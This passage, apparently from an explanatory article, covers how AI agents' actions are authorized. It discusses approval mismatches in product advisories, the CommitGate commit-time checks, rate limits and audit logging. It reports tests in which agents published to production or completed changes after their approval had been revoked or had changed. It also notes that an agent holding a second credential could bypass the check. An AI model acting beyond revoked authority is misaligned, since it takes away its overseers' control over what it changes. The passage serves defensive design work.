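This mixture of approvals appears only in Santos-Grueiro's constructed tests, but simpler mismatches have occurred in real products. He collected 17 security advisories for flaws that developers have since fixed, 13 of them in OpenClaw and two each in Cursor and Claude Code. In 12, the approval never covered what the product did. For example, Cursor showed users a command but hid its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw, for instance, ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. The advisories don't show how common such failures are.

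He also tested agents that were told to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. When the approval or a condition changed without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When the agents received a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Both models could follow the rule, but they often didn't check whether the approval and conditions still held. A notice doesn't help if the approval ends after the model's last turn.

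In tests with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, three strong models fixed bugs and published the results. The tester revoked permission to publish to production after each agent had read the approval. When the system checked only the state of the code, the agents still published to production in all 12 runs. With commit-time authorization, which checks permission when the change is about to take effect, they published to production in none of 12 further runs. In 11 of these, the agent used a separately approved test environment instead, as its instructions suggested, and in the other it stopped. Commit-time authorization also allowed all 12 publications that had a valid approval.

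LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause for human approval. In 23 runs with five models, someone changed the ticket or its approval during the pause, and LangChain then carried out 28 writes without valid authority. With CommitGate added, the system refused all 28 in matching runs. In another test, each model grouped two changes to the same ticket, both approved for version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the system with CommitGate refused the second. To approve such a group, a company needs an approval that explicitly covers both changes.

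#### Added delay and limits

CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time for the first stage of the check, compared with a simpler program that made the same decisions. These figures therefore don't measure the time added by introducing a check where none existed. The whole process, including storing the change, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 33 seconds a person needs. Heavy use of one record causes more trouble. When 16 programs tried to change the same target at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other approvals out of date.

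Revoking an approval takes longer to take effect when separate services handle approvals and tickets. The approval service issues a reservation for one exact change, and the ticket service can use it only once. Like an idempotency key, the reservation prevents the same request from taking effect twice. But if the reservation lasts ten seconds and the manager revokes the approval after one second, the change can still go through during the remaining nine.

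The check covers only the facts that someone has listed. If the refund policy doesn't mention disputed orders, the system can approve a refund while a dispute is open. The check also applies only to changes that pass through it, so an agent with a second credential could bypass it by writing to the database directly. The wholesaler can't put its own check inside Jira's storage step, so a gateway in front of Jira would still leave a short gap between the check and the change.

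### Limiting the rate

A company can also limit how fast an agent acts. PolicyLayer, which sells software that checks MCP calls, gives the example of allowing ten calls to a tool in 60 seconds. At that rate, an agent that wrongly tried to close 3,988 incidents one by one would need more than six and a half hours, which gives someone time to notice. OWASP classes rate limits as a way to reduce damage, not to prevent it.

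PolicyLayer counts calls per agent session, so 20 sessions could together make 200 calls a minute. A call limit also doesn't restrict what each call does, and a single call can delete a whole database or export every customer record. For refunds, the company should cap the total amount per day as well as the number of calls, which would catch the ten refunds of $450. For queries, it should cap the number of rows. The service or gateway has to keep these totals across all sessions, because otherwise they would reset to zero whenever an agent restarts.

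### Recording what the agent did

An approval record shows what someone agreed to, which may differ from what happened. Suppose Maria approves closing ticket 42, but a fault makes the executor close ticket 99. A useful log keeps the two apart:

```json
{"user": "maria", "agent": "support-agent",
 "approved": {"approval": 3, "ticket": 42,
              "version": 7, "status": "closed"},
 "executed": {"ticket": 99, "version": 12,
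              "status": "closed"},
 "response": 204}
```

If the log held only the approval, an investigator would look at the wrong ticket. The log must also come from the software that sends or carries out the request, because the model's account of its own actions can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues' system records the agent's calls with their arguments and effects, and Jin and colleagues' harness keeps traces that developers can replay after a failure. CommitGate also logs the decisions of the checking program and the service, and the record that changed.

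The executor should log each request before sending it and add the response when it arrives. If the request times out, the entry stays open, and someone can compare it with the service's own log. The agent's account shouldn't be able to edit either log. Because the entries may contain customers' messages and payment details, the company needs to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.
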